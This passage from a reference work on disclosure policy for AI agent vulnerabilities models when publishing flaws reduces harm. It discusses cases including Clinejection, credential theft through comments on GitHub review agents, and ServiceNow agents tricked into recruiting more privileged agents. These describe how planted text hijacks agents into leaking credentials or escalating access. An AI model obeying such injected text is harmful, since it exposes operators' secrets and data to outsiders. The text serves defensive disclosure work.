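In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether researchers should look for flaws at all. He compared two ways a flaw can become public. In the first, an honest researcher finds and publishes it, and attackers exploit it until users have patched. In the second, attackers find it first and use it secretly for a while before the public learns of it. The second is worse, but it happens only if attackers find the flaw on their own. If they usually don't, the researcher's disclosure usually leads to attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

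Finding flaws might still be worthwhile if it gradually reduced the number left in the product. Rescorla looked for such a decline in public vulnerability records and found no clear evidence of one, although he had tried to choose assumptions that would make the search look useful. He acknowledged that the data were poor. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter did find a decline in one carefully maintained operating system, OpenBSD, where researchers reported flaws in the oldest code less often as the years passed.

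For multi-agent systems, Rescorla's argument is strongest against publishing individual payloads. An attacker can look for another wording when one is blocked, so blocking it hardly reduces the supply of working payloads. The argument is weaker against publishing a finding that leads operators to stop an agent that reads strangers' email from making payments, because that change also protects them against wordings nobody has written yet.

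Rescorla had also measured how slowly people respond to a warning. In *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003), he tracked servers running a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than two thirds were still vulnerable two weeks after the flaw was announced, and some administrators acted only after a worm began exploiting it.

### A break-even calculation

The model in this part is original to this reference, and nobody has fitted it to data. It is meant to show which quantities matter and roughly how much.

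Suppose attackers already use a flaw and do one unit of harm a month to each unprotected operator. If the researcher stays silent for T months, the average operator suffers T units. Publication multiplies the attack rate by r. It also leads a share m of operators to protect themselves after d months, after which they suffer no harm. The remaining share, 1 − m, stays exposed for the whole period.

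The average operator is then exposed for m × d + (1 − m) × T months, which can be rewritten as d + (1 − m)(T − d). Multiplying by r gives the harm after publication, and this is lower than the harm under silence when

r < T / (d + (1 − m)(T − d))

If half the operators are protected after one month, average exposure over a year (T = 12) falls from 12 months to 6.5. Publication then reduces harm as long as it makes attackers less than 1.85 times as active (12/6.5). The table lists this limit for other values.

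| Share of operators who protect themselves | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.85 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

If no operators act on the warning, any increase in attacks makes publication harmful. If half act, the limit can't rise above 2, however fast they respond, because the other half remain exposed. In general, the limit can't exceed 1/(1 − m), where m is the share of operators who act. A researcher who expects few operators to respond therefore gains little from helping them respond faster, and should first look for a defence that more of them will adopt.

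In these terms, the open-exposure argument is that r is close to 1. If so, a warning that gets even a modest share of operators to act is worth publishing. But r varies between texts, and a reliable payload may raise it well above 1. The value of m is just as uncertain, since operators who read a recommendation may not adopt it.

Silence is also a weak baseline for judging publication. Suppose the researcher could report privately to a few large operators and vendors, protecting 30% of users after the same one-month delay without making attacks more frequent. Average exposure would be 8.7 months, compared with 12 under silence. If publication protects half the operators, the limit on how much it can multiply attack frequency and still be the better choice drops from 1.85 to 8.7/6.5, or 1.34. Publication that made attacks 40% more frequent would therefore be worse than private reporting.

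### Where the assumptions fail

The attack rate probably won't stay constant after publication. If it rises sixfold for one month and then returns to its old level, with half the operators protected after that month, total harm is 6 + 5.5 = 11.5 units, slightly less than the 12 units under silence. If the rate only doubles but stays doubled for the year, with the same protection, total harm is 2 + 11 = 13 units. A payload that stops working after the next model update may do less damage than a modest tool that keeps working, even if the payload causes a more alarming first week.

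The model also assumes that somebody is already exploiting the flaw. If nobody is, the old attack rate is zero and r has no meaning, so we need to know how likely attackers are to find the flaw independently. If they have a chance q of finding it at a random point in the year, and then attack as actively as they would after publication, expected exposure without publication is 6q months. If publication protects 90% of operators after one month, expected exposure is 2.1 months, so publishing reduces harm only if q is above 35%. The rediscovery rates cited earlier for ordinary software ranged from 5.7% in a year to 21.9%, though they measured different things.

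Rescorla's doubt is therefore a serious objection to publishing an obscure flaw that no one exploits. The objection is weaker if the comparison covers more than a year, because an unpublished flaw can remain dangerous for a long time. It hardly applies to a flaw that attackers already know about.

Operators also differ in how likely they are to act on a warning and how much they have to lose. Large companies may both act first and have the most to lose, in which case protecting half the operators prevents more than half the harm. It prevents less than half if the people who never read security advice are the ones who gave an agent access to everything.

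A further assumption is that protecting one operator doesn't change another's risk. But attackers who skip protected targets may spend the time they save attacking unprotected ones. In the extreme case, they carry out a fixed number of successful attacks, whoever the victims are. Protecting half the operators then doubles the harm to the other half, so total harm doesn't fall and the limit on r is 1. This is a stronger version of the problem that Arora, Telang and Xu found with workarounds.

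Self-spreading attacks violate the independence assumption more seriously. Suppose each compromised agent compromises three others on average. If half of all agents are protected at random, that average falls to 1.5 and the attack still grows. Starting from one agent, the tenth round would produce about 58 new victims if the network is large enough. If three quarters are protected, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out after about four victims on average, including the first. Protecting the extra quarter of operators therefore protects many others too.

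A small improvement to such an attack can have an equally large effect. If each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others, an outbreak ends after five victims on average. If publication raises that number to 1.2, the attack is only 1.5 times as contagious, but an outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of targets. The break-even formula, with r = 1.5, could still justify publication.

An outbreak of a self-spreading attack can also be short, as in Microsoft Research's test. A defence that operators install a month after publication may prevent the next outbreak, but it doesn't help against one that ends in an afternoon. For these attacks, a researcher should estimate how many further agents each victim reaches and whether operators can stop forwarding quickly, rather than use the break-even formula.

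### Langflow and the 20-hour figure

How quickly attackers use a publication is easier to observe than r. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow within 20 hours of the advisory. Langflow is a popular open-source program for building AI agents and workflows, and the flaw let an outsider run code on its server without logging in. The US government had already added an earlier Langflow flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025.

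The figure comes from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks and had set up decoy servers running the vulnerable software. It gives 20:05 UTC on 17 March as the time of the advisory and 16:04 the next day as the time of the first attempt to exploit the flaw, so its arithmetic is right. But 20:05 is when the advisory entered GitHub's reviewed database, and information about the flaw seems to have been public before then.

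Aviral Srivastava, who reported the flaw to Langflow on 25 February, gives an earlier date in his HackerNoon account, which says the maintainers merged a fix on 10 March and published the advisory on 16 March. A month before that, Levin (2026), in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, had described what appears to be the same flaw, with the same mistake in the same part of the program. Neither account mentions the other finder, so the two may have found it independently within weeks of each other.

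| Public event that could have informed attackers | Date in 2026 | Time until the first attempt Sysdig saw |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's article | 10 February | 36 days |
| Fix added to Langflow's public code | 10 March | 8 days |
| Advisory published, by Srivastava's account | 16 March | About 2 days |
| Advisory listed in GitHub's database | 17 March | 20 hours |

All four intervals end with the first attempt that Sysdig could see. It deployed the decoys after the advisory, within hours by its own account, so it could not have recorded attacks in February or early March. Attackers may have waited for the database listing, which many people and programs monitor, or they may already have been exploiting Langflow for weeks.

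Sysdig also writes that no public proof of concept existed at the time and that attackers built their exploits from the advisory's description. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public database of open-source flaws, contradicts this. It contains working exploit code, and its timestamps show no change after 20:16 UTC on 17 March, well before the first attempt. Elsewhere on its page, Sysdig says more precisely that no separate repository of exploit code existed on GitHub. The case therefore shows that attackers responded quickly to an advisory that included an exploit, but it is poor evidence that they can build one from a general description within a day.

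Sysdig recorded six source addresses in 48 hours, but they may have belonged to only two attackers. Four sent an identical test and probably belonged to one operator, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server. Still, one attacker went well beyond scanning and collected passwords and access keys from the decoys.

Operators had few good options in those first days. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reported that the fix was available only in a development version, so operators had to install unfinished software or block access to the vulnerable feature. OSV's record lists no fixed version, but NIST's official record (2026) says version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to respond. That deadline was three weeks after the first recorded attempt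 to exploit it.

Srivastava's account also shows how publication helped defenders. The maintainers had already merged the fix, so they at first closed the advisory without publishing it. He objected that without a public entry, automatic alerts wouldn't reach the projects that depend on Langflow. In the model's terms, an unannounced fix keeps m low, even though anyone who reads the changed code can learn about the flaw. Srivastava found this flaw while studying the fix for the earlier one, and an attacker could have done the same.

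Industry figures suggest that attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner. The Hacker News cites a report by the security company Rapid7 that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five within a year. Sysdig repeats a claim from the Zero Day Clock project that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Both figures leave out flaws that attackers never used, so a researcher can't use them to estimate how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Sysdig also cites the project's claim that 80% of public exploits appeared before the official advisory. If that is true, the advisory often isn't what starts the attacks.

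Attackers' speed affects the break-even limit less than these figures might suggest. The model assumes that attacks increase on the day of publication. If attackers instead needed a month, the responsive operators would have protected themselves by then. With half of operators responding, the limit would rise only from 1.85 to 2, because most of the harm falls on those who never act. With 90% responding, it would rise from 5.7 to 10. Fast exploitation lowers the limit most for products whose operators respond well, because it harms those operators in the short time before they protect themselves.

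### Cline's unanswered report

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose makers have claimed five million installs. On 21 December 2025 they added an AI agent that sorted problem reports from the public. The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains in *Clinejection* that anyone who could file a report could make this agent run commands and from there reach the credentials used to release new versions. Cline used a single agent connected to other automated processes, but the flaw arose from mixing outside text with instructions, which also affects multi-agent systems. Khan tested the first step of the attack on his own copy of the project.

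He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, followed up three times and got no response beyond a ticket number. On 9 February he published. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) agrees that the company hadn't dealt with the report until then, so private reporting had protected nobody for 39 days. He says that Cline removed the vulnerable processes within 30 minutes of publication. This is an extreme example of the effect that Arora and his co-authors measured in vendors.

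The repair was incomplete because Cline, while replacing its credentials, deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without users' permission. Cline considers the effect on users low. Microsoft described a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

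Khan's article probably didn't cause the attack, even though the attack came eight days after he published it on 9 February. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's public build records from 31 January to 3 February, before he published anything about the flaw. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to him claiming to hold valid credentials. If Cline really fixed the flaw within 30 minutes, someone who first learned of it from the article would have had very little time to exploit it. The thief more probably stole the credential before the article appeared, although Khan can't confirm which route the intruder used.

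Earlier publications may have helped the intruder, however. The failures matched traces left by an attack tool that Khan had released as open source, and another security company had already described the configuration mistake that Cline made. So the article on Cline may have added very little to what this attacker could do, while the earlier, general tool may have added a lot. An estimate of r for one paper can easily miss such an effect, because the tool's harm appears later, in someone else's product.

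Cline could fix the flaw by itself, so publication had to prompt only one company to act. Langflow's maintainers could write the fix, but each operator then had to install it. A public deadline is much more likely to work in a case like Cline's, because m depends on a single organisation with a reputation to protect.

### Attacks that nobody records

Neither case gives a value for r, because nobody measured the attack rate before publication. Sysdig began looking once there was an advisory. Khan checked Cline's build records because he already knew about the flaw, and to anyone else the failures might have looked like ordinary glitches. After publication, defenders know where to look, so recorded attacks can rise even if actual attacks stay the same. News reports further exaggerate the apparent effect of publication, since they rarely cover flaws that attackers ignore after publication.

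Researchers can partly correct for this by searching old records once a flaw is public. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş did so in *Before We Knew It* (2012), using data from 11 million computers with Symantec's security software. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited that early. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and afterward their number rose by up to 100,000 times.

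That study supports both sides of the dispute. Attackers had used some flaws for most of a year before the public learned of them, as Rauch had warned in 1999. But in some cases attacks increased after disclosure by far more than any limit in the table. The counts don't measure harm directly, because a secret attack on a few carefully chosen targets may do more damage per victim than a scan of the whole internet. Bilge and Dumitraş studied flaws that attackers had kept to themselves, so their largest increases are weak evidence of what would happen with a weakness that is already common knowledge.

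Past attacks will be harder to find in multi-agent systems than in conventional software. Security software can recognise a malicious file years later, but an injected instruction may be an ordinary sentence in a deleted message, and a second agent may have rephrased it before it did harm. An operator who kept no record of messages between agents can't find out afterwards whether anyone used the flaw.

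A researcher who controls the publication date can collect better evidence by running decoy copies of the affected agents for a month or two before publication and continuing afterwards. This would give at least a rough attack rate for each period. The decoys would mostly catch attackers who try many targets, so finding no attacks before publication wouldn't rule out careful use of the flaw against a few chosen companies.

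## Reporting privately when there may be no patch

A private report protects users only if someone who receives it can do something about the flaw. For an ordinary bug, that person is the vendor, but with a multi-agent system the researcher may not know at first who can act, or whether anyone can. Reporting to the vendor is usually still the right first step, because the vendor knows its product and its reply shows what kind of flaw it is.

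### Finding someone who will accept the report

Many companies list a security contact in security.txt, a file at a standard address on their website. Anthropic's file links to a submission form and a disclosure policy. If a vendor has no such file, the researcher can check platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which handle reports for many companies, and then search the web and the vendor's site.

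Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked all these places for ways to report flaws to 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from market lists by the research firm Gartner and left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They found no reporting route for 96 vendors (36%), not even an email address. About 40% ran a bounty programme, which pays for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. Most of the rest offered only a contact address.

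8% of model providers lacked a channel for reporting security flaws, compared with 68% of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms. The model provider is therefore often the easiest party to reach, even when someone else controls the permissions that make an attack possible.

The researchers then read the policies closely and used archived versions to trace 205 changes between 2018 and 2025. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The study sorts the vendors into three profiles.

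| Profile | Vendors | How they treat AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | They state which AI reports they accept, or offer a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 | They accept security reports, but their policies don't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel, and 7 refuse AI reports |

Reporting a flaw privately can still be worthwhile when a vendor's policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had such a policy but had patched a prompt-injection flaw. The study covers what vendors publish, not how they handle reports, and some policies will have changed since data collection ended in August 2025.

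### Describing the flaw so that the vendor recognises it

Of the 14 policies that name prompt injection, 10 (71%) accept reports of it. Of the 11 that name jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own safety rules, 3 (27%) accept reports of it. These percentages leave out vendors that don't mention the attack. Of all 264 vendors, only 10, or under 4%, explicitly accept reports of prompt injection.

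Google rejects jailbreak reports partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. An injection that passes between agents can affect other people, so a report about one should make this clear in its first lines.

Vendors are more likely to accept a report that describes a flaw by its consequences. All nine policies that mention improper access to data accept reports of it, and all eight that mention authorisation accept reports of authorisation flaws. In the earlier example of the payment agents, a vendor will probably accept "an outside email can get an invoice approved without authority" more readily than "the agents are vulnerable to prompt injection". The first description is also more useful to the vendor, which may be able to prevent the payment even if it can't prevent the injection.

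Piao and colleagues found that vendors who exclude AI flaws most often cite a lack of demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or expected model behaviour (seven). Five cite attacks that can't be reproduced consistently. Attacks on language models are hard to reproduce because the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If an attack succeeds in one trial out of five, an engineer who tries it three times will see nothing about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Fourteen trials give a 95% chance of seeing it, so a report to the vendor should give the success rate and suggest how many attempts to make.

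Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how and where the user accessed it, but most reporting forms only have a field for its name. For a multi-agent system, the researcher should add where the text entered, which agents passed it on, and which permission the last agent used. The researcher should also state who else has received the report, whether anything is already public, and when they intend to publish.

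The private report normally has to include the working payload, even if the published paper won't. Anthropic's bounty program, for example, pays nothing for a report too vague to reproduce. But the vendor may use an AI agent to sort incoming reports, as Cline did, so it is safer to put the payload in a separate file with a clear warning than in the report's main text.

### Setting a date

Researchers can copy one of several existing disclosure deadlines. For flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a default of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or the release of a patch if that comes first. The company may deviate from this, for instance when a maintainer is making progress. Project Zero's deadline is 90 days.

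A maintainer may want to fix a flaw but have no time. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had, by its own count, reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports were recent, so this isn't a final repair rate, but it gives an idea of the queue a new report joins. Bounty programmes are under similar pressure. According to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*, Apple has capped how many bugs one researcher can file.

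The break-even model from the previous section can indicate when waiting is worthwhile. As before, attackers do one unit of harm a month to each unprotected operator, and half the operators protect themselves one month after publication. Suppose the vendor either ships a fix on day 45 that protects everyone or never ships one. The table gives the average harm per operator over a year.

| Effect of publication on attacks | Does a fix arrive? | Publish at once | Publish after 45 days |
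|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks rise by half | Yes | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| Attacks rise by half | No | 9.75 | 10.13 |
| No change | Yes | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| No change | No | 6.50 | 7.25 |

If publication makes attacks 50% more frequent, waiting reduces harm by 0.38 units when the fix arrives and increases it by 0.38 when it doesn't, so waiting is better only if a fix is more likely than not. If publication doesn't affect attacks, waiting increases harm whether or not the fix arrives, because some operators could have protected themselves during those 45 days. The example ignores Arora et al.'s finding that vendors patch public flaws sooner, which favours publishing even earlier. If publishing a payload would greatly increase attacks, that favours waiting or leaving the payload out.

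A researcher who waits to publish may worry about losing credit or being unable to prove when they found the flaw. Publishing a hash, a short code computed from the report, solves both problems. Changing one character of the report produces a different hash, so when the report becomes public, anyone can check that it existed on the earlier date. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a public list of hashes for the flaws the company has found. The hashed text should include some random characters, or someone could guess the contents of a short report and use the hash to confirm the guess.

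### Coordinating many recipients

A flaw in a shared component can affect hundreds of systems with unconnected owners. *Comment and Control* (2026) reports that outsiders could use an AI agent to hijack many publicly available workflows for GitHub Actions and n8n, two services for automating tasks. Because many of the workflows used the same components, the researchers notified the component maintainers and, where applicable, the workflow owners, and gave them 45 days. They withheld sensitive details of cases still open.

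Notifying both maintainers and owners is sensible because an owner can remove the component or reduce its permissions if the repair is late. But each notice tells another person about the flaw, so an owner who can do nothing before the fix probably needs to be told only that a fix is coming.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues propose, would reduce the work of sending these notices. The researcher fills in one form, which first asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher must not send any such material through the system. The form then shows only the relevant fields. Six fields are required, compared with up to 20 in the 12 existing systems the team surveyed.

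The software uses the answers to produce a machine-readable report and suggest recipients, including developers, security agencies and incident databases. It then sends the report to the recipients the researcher picks. The researcher can also download the report and send it privately, and FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy by default. Organisations including the CERT Coordination Center, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the design, and several have committed to connecting their own systems.

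Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that a central channel could attract attackers looking for unpatched flaws. FLARE-AI also can't supply addresses for the thousands of operators who run their own agents, or make the recipients agree on a date.

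Large groups find it hard to keep a secret until an agreed date. Simon Willison's weblog quotes an account of flaws in the programming language PHP that several security firms had reported. News of the flaws leaked in October 2026, and one firm then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others build their own exploits. A researcher coordinating several vendors should agree with them beforehand on what to publish if the secret gets out, and should share the payload only with people who need it to test a fix.

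Coordination also becomes harder if the owner of the shared part refuses to change it. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a dispute over the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. Researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic to change a design that they said put up to 200,000 servers at risk. Anthropic replied that the protocol was working as intended, but agreed that the design was not a secure default. By then, ten tools and agents that use the protocol had their own vulnerability records. After such a refusal, the researcher has to report the flaw to each downstream maintainer, who can protect only their own product.

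### Three bounties and no advisory

In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported that outsiders could hijack an Anthropic agent that reviews proposed code changes on GitHub. Text in a proposal could make the agent reveal the project's access credentials. Guan (2026) explains in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that he then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to show the same weakness in agents from Google and GitHub. All three companies paid him.

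| Vendor | Bounty | Reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical severity, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | First a known issue of no significant risk, later an "architectural limitation" | Said it was looking for ways to restrict access further |

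*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft neither published advisories nor assigned CVEs, the public identifiers for known flaws. Guan told Lyons that some users had locked their projects to a vulnerable version and might never learn that it was vulnerable. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* adds that scanning tools won't flag a flaw without a CVE. The three companies didn't answer Lyons's questions.

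Anthropic did respond in a later dispute with Guan, over a flaw in one of its sandboxes. The company had fixed the flaw before Guan reported it, and *Even Claude agrees* quotes a spokesperson who pointed out that the fix was in the company's public code, where "anyone can view" it. As with Langflow, though, a visible but unannounced fix may help attackers more than operators.

The vendors had no complete fix to announce, which is a better excuse for the missing advisories, but they could still have told operators what to do in the meantime. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's view that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with a different payload, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. Google's agent kept the same tools. Anthropic had already written a useful warning in its documentation,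 which advised operators to run the agent only on trusted contributions and to require approval for outsiders, but existing users were unlikely to look there.

A researcher who is offered a bounty therefore can't assume that the vendor will warn users. The researcher should ask in the initial report whether the vendor will publish an advisory and request a CVE. If the vendor declines, the researcher will have to warn users and, before accepting the bounty, should check whether the programme's terms restrict publication.

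### Whether prompt injection should be treated like malware

A year before these disclosures, the security researcher Michael Bargury rejected private reporting for individual prompt injections in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025). He wrote that when a vendor blocks one, another turns up, often the same day. Calling the flaw fixed then misleads users, because an attacker who takes control of an agent can still do anything the agent can do. How much power to give an agent is a design choice that carries risks, and Bargury thinks users can't judge those risks without vivid examples of successful attacks.

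Bargury proposes treating prompts like malware. Security teams share each new malicious program, or at least its hash, as widely and quickly as they can, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Nobody claims that malware is fixed because one hash is on a blocklist. Bargury would still use vulnerability disclosure when a vendor has made a risky choice by mistake, but he argues that the report should be about the agent's architecture rather than one prompt.

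Prompts differ from malware in two ways. Defenders usually find malware after an attacker has used it, whereas a prompt written in a laboratory may be new to attackers. A hash also lets defenders recognise a malware file without being able to run it, but hashes are nearly useless for recognising prompts, because changing one word changes the hash. Defenders would need the text itself, which attackers could copy. Bargury's proposal therefore suits prompts found in real attacks much better than prompts that researchers have optimised.

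His critics can also point out that vendors can fix much of what makes an injection dangerous. Guan's attack was serious because text from strangers could reach agents that had credentials and powerful tools. Vendors can remove a tool, narrow a permission or change a default without solving prompt injection. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team similarly described a flaw in another of Anthropic's GitHub tools as a way for secrets to leak when an agent processes untrusted text. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports that about one in six of the company's first 140 or so generative-AI reports led to a mitigation, a rate similar to that of its wider bounty programme.

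For flaws of this kind, a short embargo protects users while the vendor makes the change. If Cline had acted on Khan's private report in the first week, it could have removed the vulnerable processes before the public knew about the flaw, and perhaps before the intruder arrived.

Bargury's position allows for most of this, since permissions and data paths are part of an agent's architecture. The remaining dispute is whether to publish a particular prompt before the vendor has limited what that prompt can do. The case for publishing immediately is strong if the vendor plans no change, but weak if the vendor is two weeks from changing the agent's permissions.

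### ServiceNow's intended behaviour

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests and records, and its Now Assist product includes teams of AI agents. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that hostile text in a record could make a harmless-looking agent recruit more powerful ones. The agents could then read and change other records and email their contents out, even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.

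AppOmni told The Hacker News (2025) that the other agents ran with the privileges of the user who had started the interaction, unless an operator had configured them differently. An attacker with few privileges could therefore plant text and wait for a user with more privileges to have an agent work on it.

Costello reported this to ServiceNow, which confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks. It would make no other changes, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI, since the default options allowed it. ServiceNow was right in the sense that it had designed the agents to find and recruit each other, but a customer who accepts those defaults has hardly agreed to let a stranger's text trigger actions with an administrator's rights.

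Here the operators could act without the vendor. daily.dev's summary lists measures such as supervising the agents and separating their duties. But someone had to tell the operators, and a note in the documentation mainly reaches those already reading about the feature. AppOmni sells security products for this kind of software, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the finding, but publication was also the most realistic way to reach ServiceNow's customers.

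The AI Agent Index records that ServiceNow has a disclosure programme, and classifies AppOmni's finding as risk research, not an incident. AppOmni showed the danger without an attack on a customer. The reporting channel worked, but ServiceNow didn't adopt a safer default. It did respond to the private report by updating its documentation and stating clearly that no patch was coming, which left little reason to delay publication further.

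### After silence or a refusal

A vendor that doesn't answer may have lost the report, so the researcher should try another contact within a week or two, such as a named engineer or the bounty platform's staff. If that fails, the researcher can go to the CERT Coordination Center, which can contact the vendor, or to another party that could limit the damage, such as the maintainer of the framework or the marketplace that distributes an add-on.

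The planned publication date should stay the same throughout. If it was in the first message, repeating it later is unlikely to look like a threat.

A researcher learns more from a refusal than from silence, and the refusal may not be final. GitHub first closed Guan's report because it couldn't reproduce the attack and considered the issue known. He replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of attack, and the company reopened the case. One appeal with new evidence is worthwhile, but repeating the same arguments a third or fourth time mostly delays operators from protecting themselves.

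If the vendor still says the behaviour is intended, the researcher should ask it to document the risk and should quote its reply accurately in the paper, so that operators know not to wait for a patch. The vendor's refusal to change the behaviour also removes the main reason for an embargo, unless another party is still working on a fix.

### Legal protection for researchers

A safe-harbour clause in a disclosure policy is the vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI but in only 18% of the others. That is roughly 54 policies in total, so about one in five of the 264 vendors makes this promise.

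Even a good safe harbour clause may not clearly cover AI research. HackerOne's record of a retired Anthropic programme marks a general safe harbour as present but leaves the separate field for an AI safe harbour empty. This doesn't mean Anthropic would sue anyone, but a researcher who wants to test a model's behaviour, and not just the software around it, should ask for written confirmation that the clause applies.

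In multi-agent systems, the clause has a more basic limit, because a vendor can make promises only for itself. If a test message spreads from the vendor's agents to those of a customer or a stranger, the clause doesn't bind those people, and it doesn't bind prosecutors either. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or apply in other countries.

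Some material is illegal to possess whatever the researcher's motive. Longpre and colleagues warn that this can apply to child sexual abuse material, including synthetic images, and that even submitting it as evidence may be an offence. They consider legal protection for good-faith researchers essential and note that better reporting systems don't settle who is liable.

It is safest to test on a separate copy with invented data, as *Comment and Control* did with the workflows it had collected. On a live network, a researcher needs the operator's permission and a reliable way to keep the test from reaching anyone else's agents. Someone who has accidentally tested without permission or reached other people's agents should stop, keep a record and talk to a lawyer before sending the report.

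### A rule for patchable, configurable and inherent flaws

How long to keep a finding private depends mainly on who can reduce the danger. The periods in this table are judgements based on the cases and deadlines above, because no study has tested them on multi-agent systems.

| Kind of flaw | How to recognise it | Private stage | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchable | A vendor or maintainer can make a change that stops the attack in its product | Full report with a deadline of 45 to 90 days | When users can install the fix, or at the deadline |
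| Configurable | Operators can stop the attack with a setting or narrower permissions | Two to four weeks for the vendor to change the default or prepare an advisory | The warning and the protective settings, even if the vendor calls the behaviour intended |
| Inherent | No known change stops the attack, though operators can limit the damage | A few days' notice to any vendor that the paper names | A general warning straight away, with a separate decision about any payload |

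The researcher often can't classify a flaw before hearing from the vendor. In that case it is reasonable to treat the flaw as patchable and give the vendor two weeks to say what it plans to change and by when. If neither the vendor nor any other maintainer can say, the finding moves to one of the other two rows. A promise only to "improve the model" doesn't count, because nobody can check when that is finished.

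A finding may also belong in all three rows. In the payment agents example, the vendor can stop the second agent from treating a summary as an approval. Until it does, customers can require a person to confirm each payment. The first agent will still tend to repeat hidden instructions after both changes. The researcher can warn about that tendency immediately without naming the product, give the vendor up to four weeks to tell its customers about the confirmation setting, and keep the route to the payment agent private until the fix is out or the deadline has passed.

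## Choosing how much technical detail to publish

A researcher who has decided to publish a paper about an attack must also choose how much detail to include. They can publish each part of the paper in full, describe it more vaguely, share it with only a few people or leave it out. The table lists the parts from least to most useful to an attacker and shows what other people lose when each is left out.

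| Item | What defenders lose without it | What reviewers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a weakness | Any reason to examine their own systems | The subject of the paper |
| Class of weakness | The ability to recognise it in systems nobody has tested | A way to judge whether the finding is new |
| Success rates | Knowledge of which models and settings are safer | The main evidence that the attack works |
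| Names of affected products | Knowledge of whether the warning is about them | A check that the systems are real and in use |
| Exact entry points | The place to put a block, and the place to look in old logs | A check that an outsider could really get in that way |
| Working payloads | A test of whether a fix holds | The ability to repeat the trials |
| Automated attack tools | A way to test each new version and new variants | A comparison with other tools |

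The best argument for treating the bottom rows differently from the top ones is that researchers can share some details privately with the people who need them. The payload is needed mainly by the maintainers who have to test a fix and the reviewers who have to check the result, and the researcher can send it to both. But leaving out the class of weakness hurts every operator who might have recognised it, and the researcher has no other way to reach most of them.

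The order can change from case to case. Naming a closed commercial product gives an attacker little help, because the attacker still has to find a way in, but when a report names an open-source framework, a skilled reader can look for entry points in the source code.

### Seven papers and what they held back

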